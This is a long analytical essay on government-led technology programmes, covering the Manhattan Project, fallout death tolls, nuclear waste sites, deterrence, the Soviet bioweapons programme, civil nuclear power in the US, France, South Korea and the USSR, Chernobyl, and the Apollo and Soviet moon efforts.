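The Americans started the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of investigators who followed the Allied armies into Europe, had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left on grounds of conscience, but almost nobody else did. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a group of project scientists in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to observers before using it on a city. Officials went ahead without a demonstration.

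The United States was still at war with Japan, so officials had a reason to continue that had nothing to do with Germany. The momentum of a large programme probably played a part too.

The army estimated that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 105,000 people immediately (Meyers, 2019, *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*). Estimates that include people who died of burns, injuries and radiation by the end of 1945 go up to about 210,000.

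The main benefit claimed for the bombings is that they ended the war sooner. Gosling's official history credits the project with helping to end it, and Japan offered to surrender within a day of the Nagasaki bombing. But the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still argue over which mattered more. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study, concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an American invasion.

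Even if the survey was right, ending the war a few months earlier could have saved many lives. China lost roughly 15 million people in eight years of war, or about 150,000 a month. If people had kept dying at that rate, ending the war six weeks earlier would have saved about as many lives in China alone as the bombs took, while ending it one week earlier would have saved far fewer. This argument for the bombings therefore depends on how much they shortened the war, which nobody knows.

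The project's peaceful benefits are easier to establish. In 1946 the reactor at Oak Ridge began supplying hospitals and laboratories with radioactive isotopes, which doctors now use in tens of millions of scans and treatments a year. Doctors had already used isotopes from particle accelerators in the 1930s, but the project made them cheap and plentiful. The project also left behind a system of national laboratories. The Department of Energy, which now runs the Genesis Mission for AI, descends directly from the wartime organisation and still owns its main sites, according to the department's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*.

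### How many people did nuclear testing kill?

After the Soviet test of 1949, the US government wanted to develop new bombs faster. The Korean War then tied up the ships and aircraft needed for tests in the Pacific, so in 1951 the government began exploding bombs above ground in Nevada. Winds carried radioactive dust across the country, rain washed it onto pasture, and people consumed it in milk from the cows that grazed there.

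Estimates of the American death toll from nuclear test fallout differ by a factor of more than thirty. The lowest comes from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Cancer Institute, and appears in CDC's *Feasibility Study of Weapons Test Fallout*. They multiplied estimated radiation doses by the known cancer risk per unit of radiation, and predicted about 11,000 extra cancer deaths from radiation outside the body, counting fallout from foreign tests as well as from Nevada. CDC also cites an estimate of 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, which most patients survive, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

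In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2021), the economist Meyers used death records to compare death rates in each county before and after its first heavy fallout with those in counties that had not yet had any. Death rates rose by about 2.5 percent, which implies 359,600 extra deaths over ten years. A different method, based on five-year averages of fallout, gave an estimate of between 87,700 and 279,900. Deaths from car accidents, which radiation shouldn't affect, did not rise significantly.

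Much of the gap arises because Meyers and the health agencies counted different deaths. The agencies left out deaths from causes other than cancer because they had no reliable way to estimate them. In Meyers's main model, deaths from all causes rose 4.4 times as much as deaths from cancer. Meyers's estimates for cancer deaths alone run from 21,100 to 80,900, about two to seven times the agencies' 11,000. The agencies also called their own estimates crude, and the 11,000 excludes cancers from radioactive material that people swallowed or breathed in.

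There are also good reasons to doubt Meyers's highest figure. The average American received about 1.2 milligrays of external radiation from fallout over fifty years, roughly what people get from natural sources in one year. Some organs, especially children's thyroids, received much more. But fallout could have killed hundreds of thousands of people only if low doses were far deadlier than studies of Japanese bomb survivors suggest. The death rates in Meyers's study also peak four or five years after the fallout, while most cancers caused by radiation take longer to kill.

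The results are also sensitive to the ages of people in each county. In the 2019 draft, adjusting for age cut the estimate from about 429,000 deaths to 157,000. The 2021 model that produced the 359,600 figure has no age adjustment, although Meyers reports that adding one to the five-year model made little difference. On this evidence, the death toll seems most likely to be between ten thousand and several tens of thousands of Americans. A larger toll is possible, but other researchers would need to confirm it.

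The worldwide toll is probably much larger, though it is spread over a very long time. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* cites research suggesting that atmospheric tests will eventually cause at least two million deaths from cancer and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) gives a compatible estimate of 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses from radioactive carbon alone. Most would be cancers, and about half of those would be fatal at present survival rates.

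Von Hippel calculated his figure by assuming that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk, and nobody will ever be able to distinguish the resulting deaths from other cancer deaths. People will receive about 90 percent of the radiation from this carbon after 2050, over thousands of years, so anyone who discounts the distant future will give most of these deaths little weight.

### The contaminated sites

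Hanford went on making plutonium until the late 1980s. Its 177 underground tanks hold about 55 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste, and officials assume some are leaking. Finishing the clean-up will cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work lasting until 2086, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Building and running Hanford during the war cost around $9 billion in today's money. The clean-up will cost at least forty times as much, although most of the waste dates from the Cold War.

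The US government has finished cleaning up 92 of its 107 contaminated nuclear sites. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy estimates the rest will cost more than half a trillion dollars. Poor management accounts for some of the expense. GAO has calculated that setting more of the less radioactive waste at Hanford in a concrete-like mixture instead of glass could save up to $210 billion.

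Mayak, in the Urals, was the Soviet Union's equivalent of Hanford. From 1949 its managers poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. In 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated thousands of square kilometres. Officials evacuated more than 10,000 people, many of them months later and without telling them why. The Soviet government did not publicly admit to the explosion until 1989.

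### Secrecy and legal immunity

Companies pollute too, but they usually lack one protection that weapons programmes had, the power to classify information. The Atomic Energy Commission both built the American weapons and judged their safety. Before the first Nevada tests in 1951, it handed out flyers assuring residents that they were in no danger. Meyers cites records released decades later that show that test officials knew of the health risks and that the commission tried to suppress medical studies of them. The Soviet authorities could hide far more, because they also controlled the press and the courts.

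The officials had some concern for safety. Meyers estimates that the other American sites they considered would have exposed people to 1.6 to 5.5 times as much pollution as the Nevada site did. But people who believed the flyers had no reason to stop giving their children fresh milk after a test.

It was also hard to sue the government over the weapons programmes. In 1984 a federal judge ruled in favour of ten people who blamed fallout for cancers in themselves or their relatives. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987, because US law bars damages claims over the government's policy judgements. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, which had paid more than $2 billion by 2015. For decades the scheme treated only 22 counties as downwind of the Nevada site, although Meyers found effects across the country.

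Tobacco and asbestos companies also hid the dangers of their products for decades, but courts eventually made them pay, and lawsuits drove the largest American asbestos company into bankruptcy. Lawsuits would also have bankrupted a company that had spread fallout over 160 million people, though its insurers would probably have stopped it long before then. Immunity from lawsuits therefore makes a programme more likely to cause harm, because the people who decide how much risk to take don't pay for the damage.

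### Rivalry, and the plan that might have prevented it

The largest tests came when relations between the superpowers were at their worst. In 1961 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 60 percent of all the explosive power ever tested in the atmosphere, according to von Hippel's figures. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that some of the tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

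After the Cuban Missile Crisis and years of public protest, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, which ended most of the fallout that government tests had caused.

Governments might have avoided the nuclear arms race altogether. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

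The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections settled later, which would have left the Americans disarmed with no way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the Americans still had bombs. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

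A better offer might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Still, the plan came at the only time when one country had a nuclear monopoly to trade away. The rivalry continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

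### Has deterrence been worth the risk?

The greatest benefit claimed for nuclear weapons is that they have prevented another world war. Great powers fought two in the 31 years before 1945 and none in the 81 years since. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because even the winner of a nuclear war would be ruined. The Cuban Missile Crisis supports this, since both leaders backed away from a war they might have risked without nuclear weapons.

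John Mueller, another political scientist, argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to deter the great powers from fighting each other, even without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have failed to prevent many smaller wars. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain had the bomb. Nuclear threats can also protect an aggressor, as when Russia used them to discourage other countries from defending Ukraine.

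The most serious objection is that deterrence has nearly failed by accident. In 1979 an American warning centre mistook a training exercise for a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides opened the case used to authorise a nuclear strike.

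The safeguards sometimes came down to one person's judgement, although people who trust deterrence point out that somebody caught the mistake every time. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. This is an extreme case of Sah's single decision-maker, and no later success could make up for one terrible decision.

A rough calculation shows that the two sides would have to settle how likely nuclear war is and how often the great powers would fight without nuclear weapons. Suppose that without these weapons, the great powers would fight a war that killed 60 million people once a century, or 600,000 a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent all such wars, but that a nuclear war would kill 600 million. That toll is plausible, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Poison in our Communities* cites research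 estimating that even a regional nuclear war would starve hundreds of millions. Nuclear weapons would then save lives on average only if the chance of nuclear war stayed below 0.1 percent a year. If the great powers would otherwise fight every thirty years, the limit would rise to about 0.3 percent.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't show that the risk is low. If the annual risk had been 1 percent, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years. Deterrence may have saved more lives than any other product of a state programme, or the world may have been lucky, and the historical record is consistent with either explanation.

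### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons are a clearer test, because two governments faced the same technology and chose differently. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1972. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. It put much of the work under Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines.

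The treaty had no inspection system, so Soviet officials could cheat with little risk of being caught, but they also could not check on the Americans. Former Soviet scientists later recalled being told that the United States was cheating too.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a leading American expert on biological weapons, found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team that interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

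The leak killed far fewer people than nuclear testing did, but the programme had much less benefit to offset its harms, because an arsenal can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Soviet planners could have defended the programme as insurance against American cheating. The Americans had in fact stopped, but secrecy on both sides made that hard to verify. The four forces behind the nuclear harms (plentiful money, secrecy, legal immunity and fear of a rival) were all present. This time they produced great danger and almost no benefit, which fits the tilt hypothesis much better than the idea that governments increase benefits and harms together.

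Private groups have come nowhere near this scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and killed nobody with them. State resources made the Soviet programme possible, but a government that has such resources can still decide against these weapons. The United States had the money and expertise to continue its own programme, and one presidential decision was enough to stop it.

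## Why did government-backed nuclear power succeed in some countries and stall in others?

Civil nuclear power is a better test of the amplification claim than the weapons programmes it grew out of, because many governments backed roughly the same technology in different ways. The French state ordered dozens of nearly identical reactors. American utilities, overseen by a federal regulator, bought theirs from competing companies. In the Soviet Union, a few ministries designed, built and ran all the reactors.

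All of these reactors split uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam to drive a turbine. A coolant carries the heat away, and in most designs a second material, the moderator, slows neutrons so that they split more atoms.

### How a naval engine became the standard reactor

In the early 1950s nobody knew which coolant and moderator would give the cheapest electricity. Britain and France chose gas and graphite, while Canada chose heavy water, a rare form of water that absorbs few neutrons. The US Navy wanted an engine small enough for a submarine. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, favoured the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running less than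 four years after work began, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this head start explains why light-water reactors dominate the market, although experts considered other designs better. Builders learn from each plant, so the design with the most orders gets cheaper and wins more orders. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 110 and the cost falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles, while a rival design starts at 100 and falls by 20 percent with each doubling. If a government pays for eight light-water plants, the cost drops to about 80. A utility will then choose light water over the untried rival at 100, even though building eight plants of the rival design would have cut its cost to about 51.

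Public money and private optimism added to the Navy's push. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal nuclear agency, gave early plants help such as free fuel. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold utilities 14 complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but utilities took those prices as a guide to the real cost. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), utilities had ordered most of the country's existing plants before anyone knew what the first commercial ones cost to build and run. The US government also financed more than half of all reactor exports outside the Soviet bloc, and in 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design for the American design.

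The Navy's early choice narrowed the options before anyone had compared them at full scale, but it is less clear that this did much harm. Britain's state-run electricity industry stayed with gas cooling instead, and its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. The rejected designs might have improved with equal funding, but nobody can be sure.

### One agency as promoter and inspector

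A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage companies to build reactors and also to make sure that the reactors were safe.

In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped victims' total claims at the combined $560 million, or 8 percent of the estimated damage. Utilities would probably not have built reactors without the cap, so it made possible both the electricity and the accidents that followed. It also gave owners less to lose by skimping on safety.

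By the mid-1960s companies were planning much larger reactors, and the commission's experts updated the study and estimated that an accident might kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission didn't publish that estimate, which came out only in 1973. By then some of its own researchers were openly questioning whether the emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

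Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. The ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed the safety inspectors, and neither made the private company that owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant prepare for a very large tsunami. When one hit in 2011, three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company, and Japan created an independent regulator in 2012.

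France is the main counterexample. Its inspectors did not become fully independent of the government until 2006, after the country had built almost all of its reactors, and no French reactor accident has killed members of the public. An accident is probably more likely when a government both promotes and inspects nuclear power, but there have been too few accidents to measure how much more likely.

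### The French and Korean programmes

After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government decided to replace oil with nuclear power in making electricity. The state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches from one manufacturer, and they came to supply about three quarters of the country's electricity. Reactors in the first standard series took 65 to 90 months to build, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

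Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called France's programme arguably the most successful nuclear expansion in any industrialised country, and credited centralised decisions, standard designs and stable rules. But Grubler found that the last reactors cost about three and a half times as much per unit of capacity as the first. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used official figures published in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the rise. Costs fell as EDF, the state utility, built more reactors of the same size and type, but the move to larger reactors still made the fleet more expensive.

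Reactors built to standard designs also share faults, so France's 56 reactors gave it much less protection against a large loss of output than 56 unrelated designs would have. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in the pipes of one reactor, and inspections then found the same problem in others. With so many reactors shut for checks and repairs, French nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than thirty years, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980.

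South Korea first imported large reactors that foreign companies had already developed, and later designed its own. One state-controlled utility designs, builds, owns and runs the plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that construction costs fell continuously in South Korea but in none of the other six countries it covers. But the utility supplied the Korean figures. In 2013 prosecutors indicted 100 people, including a former head of the utility, in a scandal involving forged safety certificates for reactor parts. Close ties between builder, owner and suppliers may have kept costs down and made cheating easier.

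State ownership alone doesn't explain the French success. In 2007 EDF began building a reactor of a new design at Flamanville, in Normandy. It planned to finish in five years but took seventeen, and spent about four times the original budget. The state still owned EDF, but the company had not started a reactor for more than a decade, and it was building only one.

### Why American construction stalled

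According to Pielke's figures, American reactors built in the late 1960s cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and the most expensive later ones cost nearly $11,000. Many people blame the increase on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted, and on the new safety rules that followed.

The accident did raise costs. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering, a nuclear researcher, explained that almost every American plant was a one-off, so engineers had to work out separate changes for each. When French engineers had to respond to Chernobyl, they could apply a few solutions across the whole fleet.

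But 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, as Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. Interest rates had risen, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Regulation can't explain all the differences between plants either. The St. Lucie-2 reactor in Florida was under construction at the time of the accident, yet its builders finished it in only six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt, while other plants under the same regulator cost three times as much.

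Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power has to get more expensive as countries build more of it. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built, and found no built-in tendency for costs to rise. Koomey and colleagues answered that in recent decades costs had fallen only in South Korea, where nobody had independently audited the figures. They also objected that the French data left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that the study left out interest costs altogether. In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that interest varies so much by country and period that including it would hide any trend in construction costs.

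Interest makes construction delays expensive. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest, spread evenly over the years of construction. At 8 percent interest, the total is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $8.2 billion if it takes twelve. A government that borrows at 4 percent would pay about $6.4 billion over the same twelve years. Cheap public credit can therefore sustain a slow project that would ruin a private utility, but it passes the risk to taxpayers.

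Koomey and colleagues are more convincing on the general trend, since costs rose almost everywhere. But both sides agree that the increases varied widely between countries, partly because of national institutions. The evidence from France and South Korea suggests that a government does best when it commits to a proven design and has one experienced organisation build it many times. This fits the earlier finding that a central programme is better at carrying out a known plan than at discovering a new one.

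### How Chernobyl happened

The Soviet Union also had central control, standard designs and a large building programme. Its RBMK reactor, which descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, used graphite as the moderator and water only as the coolant. This created a danger that light-water reactors do not have. If the water in a light-water reactor boils away, the reactor loses its moderator and the chain reaction slows down. In an RBMK, the graphite stays in place but there is less water to absorb neutrons, so the reaction can speed up, boil more water and speed up further.

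On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a delayed safety test. The reactor was at very low power, with some safety systems switched off and nearly all of its control rods pulled out. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to drop into the core. The rods absorbed neutrons to slow the reaction, but graphite sections at their ends first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which sped the reaction up for a few seconds. The power surged, explosions destroyed the reactor, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for more than a week.

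Engineers had noticed the problem with the control rods at another plant in 1983, but the designers hadn't fixed it and the operators at Chernobyl didn't understand the danger. Officials had kept quiet about a partial meltdown at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975. After the explosion, the government waited 36 hours to tell local people, and other countries found out when Swedish instruments detected the radiation, as Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) recount in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. More than 500,000 people worked on the emergency and the clean-up, which cost an estimated $68 billion.

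Operators at Three Mile Island had also misread what their reactor was doing, and about half of its core melted. But the plant had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, and almost all of the radioactive material stayed inside. Researchers have found no clear rise in deaths from the accident. An American utility could not have got a licence for a reactor like Chernobyl's, so government involvement reduced the harm in the United States, while secrecy and unchecked authority increased it in the Soviet Union.

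### How the deaths compare

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands developed thyroid cancer, mostly after drinking contaminated milk as children, but only 1 to 2 percent of these cancers are fatal, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll differ enormously. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies predicted up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 the cancer researcher Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. A report for Green politicians in the European Parliament estimated up to 60,000. A 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and colleagues put the toll at 985,000, but it attributed to radiation many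 deaths that probably had other causes, including the poverty and heavy drinking that followed the Soviet collapse. Cardis's figure is probably the most useful for comparing Chernobyl with air pollution, because it covers the whole continent and counts small risks spread over many people.

The website Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The figure is about 18 for oil, 3 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind and 0.02 for solar. For nuclear power it is 0.03, which includes about 2,300 deaths from Fukushima, nearly all caused by the evacuation, but only about 430 from Chernobyl. Reactors have produced a little over 100,000 terawatt-hours so far, so every additional 1,000 deaths would raise the nuclear rate by about 0.01.

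| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal deaths for each nuclear death |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 0.03 | about 900 |
| 16,000 | 0.2 | about 135 |
| 60,000 | 0.6 | about 40 |
| 985,000 | 10 | 2.5 |

Nuclear power comes out safer than coal even with the highest estimate. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that a coal plant supplying the same electricity would have killed far more people than the accident did. That comparison is less secure because it assumes the coal plant runs until 2023, while Chernobyl's last reactor closed in 2000. A coal plant that closed earlier would have killed fewer people.

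The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 (range 420,000 to 7 million), because utilities would otherwise have burned more coal and gas. Much of this benefit depended on government support, since private companies would have built far fewer reactors without naval research, liability caps and state-owned utilities. On these figures, early government involvement increased the benefits of nuclear power far more than its harms.

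Deaths per terawatt-hour leave out the risk that civil programmes can help a country to build nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Kharecha and Hansen's central estimate is that nuclear power saved about 47,000 lives a year. If civil reactors raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 600 million people by one in 10,000, they would cause an average of 60,000 deaths a year, more than the number saved. The true increase may be much smaller, since most nuclear powers made their bombs in military plants and ordinary light-water reactors are poorly suited to making bomb material, but nobody can measure such a small probability.

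### What did it cost to stop building?

If reactors save lives by replacing coal, more people die when countries stop building them. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs were falling and construction was accelerating until the late 1960s and 1970s, when both trends reversed. Lang calculated that up to 9.5 million deaths could have been avoided if the early trends had continued. This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the early fall in costs would have lasted. Many of the cheap early plants were small, or came from manufacturers selling at a loss.

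Makarin and colleagues found that, after Chernobyl, reactor construction slowed most in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. Using satellite data, they also found that after a nuclear plant opened, particle pollution in the nearest city fell by more than 15 percent. They estimated that the slowdown left the world with 389 fewer plants, and that the extra pollution shortened people's lives by a total of 318 million years.

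The authors warn against taking this number literally, and there are good reasons to think it is too high. It includes 141 million years lost in the United States, where no company began a new reactor between 1979 and 2009. The American fleet kept growing through the mid-1980s only because utilities were finishing plants they had started earlier, so growth would have stopped soon afterwards even without the Chernobyl accident. The calculation also overstates the pollution avoided, because it multiplies the number of missing reactors by the savings from a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors.

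Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the loss would still be 32 million years of life, far more than the direct harm from Chernobyl. If that accident eventually kills 60,000 people and each loses 20 years, the total is 1.2 million years. The largest harm in the history of civil nuclear power may therefore have come from not building reactors. This supports the hypothesis that governments can reduce a technology's benefits and harms together, and in this case the lost benefits appear to have been much larger than the harms avoided.

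It is harder to say how much of this governments caused. Their role is clearest in Germany, where the government shut about half of the country's reactors after Fukushima and utilities burned more fossil fuel instead. Makarin and colleagues cite research that puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In the United States, high interest rates and unexpectedly expensive plants had stopped new orders before most politicians turned against nuclear power.

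Industries that competed with nuclear power also used the political system against it. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against it, while those sponsored by other unions did not. Makarin and colleagues can't prove that the money changed anyone's vote, but the pattern fits the argument that a system with many veto points gives opponents many chances to stop a project.

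The Soviet Union's secretive and badly run nuclear programme also helped to hold back safer reactors in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, a lack of openness and decisions made by too few people. Makarin and colleagues add that democracies built so few new reactors that they kept old ones running for longer, which raised the risk of further accidents.

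### The overhaul of American regulation

The US government is now trying to undo the slowdown. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries a proportionate risk. Most estimates of deaths from Chernobyl and weapons tests rely on the same assumption.

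In March 2026 NRC officials expected to meet the executive order's deadline and planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* explains that the agency also finished its first comprehensive overhaul of reactor licensing since 1989 that month. Officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less, Nuclear Engineering International reports. In the autumn the NRC issued rules that shorten disputed hearings and let companies reuse safety information from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

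Faster licensing will probably help less than its supporters hope. Licensing the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years, but building them took more than eleven, and they cost over twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Chinese builders have recently taken four to six years per reactor, and China's nuclear output rose from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* If the French and Korean experience is a guide, the United States would gain more from building one design repeatedly than from approving many designs quickly.

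The changes also partly restore the old dual role, because the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and another order from May 2025 expanded its part in approving test reactors. The NRC can now rely on some of that work when it licenses commercial reactors. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed one of the agency's commissioners, which may make the others more reluctant to refuse a licence. The NRC (2026) maintains that it has become faster without making reactors less safe. Reactor accidents are so rare that it could take decades to find out whether this is true, and a single serious accident could stop construction again.

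## What did the space race produce, and for whom?

Civil nuclear power did best where one organisation kept building a design it already understood. Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon, had no proven design to repeat. It needed a rocket many times more powerful than any then flying, and the president had promised the public a landing by a fixed date.

### How missiles led to the Moon

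The first large rockets were weapons. Wernher von Braun's engineers built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and later worked for the US Army. In the Soviet Union, Sergei Korolev designed the R-7 missile to carry a nuclear warhead to America. The R-7 was a poor weapon because crews needed hours to prepare it for launch, but on 4 October 1957 it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Two months later, the United States made its first attempt to launch a satellite, and the rocket exploded on live television.

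In 1958 the US government created NASA, a civilian space agency. After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space contest that the United States could win. They favoured a Moon landing partly because both countries would need a new rocket for it, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter less. In May Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and later told NASA's head in private, "I'm not that interested in space."

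NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 percent of all federal spending (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). Private companies did most of the work on Apollo. In 1965 NASA employed 34,300 people directly, while its contractors employed 376,700. Ten companies received nearly 70 percent of the contract money. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, disliked expanding the government payroll and hoped that contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry.

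Kennedy's goal was easy to check, but it left engineers free to decide how to reach it. John Houbolt, a mid-level NASA engineer, went over his superiors' heads to argue for leaving the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. NASA adopted the plan in 1962, which let it fly each mission on a single rocket. Haste contributed to the deaths of three astronauts in January 1967, when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. NASA spent the next 20 months making the capsule safer. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969.

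### Why the Soviet moon rocket failed

The Soviet moon effort was less centralised than the American one, even though the Soviet state was far more centralised. Soviet leaders did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy. Several design bureaus shared the work, and their heads competed for money and political favour. Vladimir Chelomei, who employed Khrushchev's son, won approval for a separate flight around the Moon. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, quarrelled with Korolev over fuel and refused to make engines for Korolev's moon rocket, the N1.

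Korolev turned to a bureau that made aircraft engines and could supply only fairly small ones. The N1's first stage therefore needed 30 engines, while the American Saturn V's needed five. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them work is 95 percent with five engines but only 74 percent with 30. The N1 could survive losing a few engines if its control system shut down the right ones.

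American engineers fired the Saturn V's whole first stage on the ground before it flew. Korolev's bureau never built a test stand for this, to save time and money, so the 30 engines of the Soviet N1 moon rocket first ran together in flight. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad 17 days before Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon.

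Secrecy made these problems harder to correct, because few people outside the bureaus could compare the rival plans or question the lack of testing. Even Korolev's name was a state secret until he died in 1966. The government abandoned the N1 in 1974 and did not admit until 1989 that it had tried to land anyone on the Moon.

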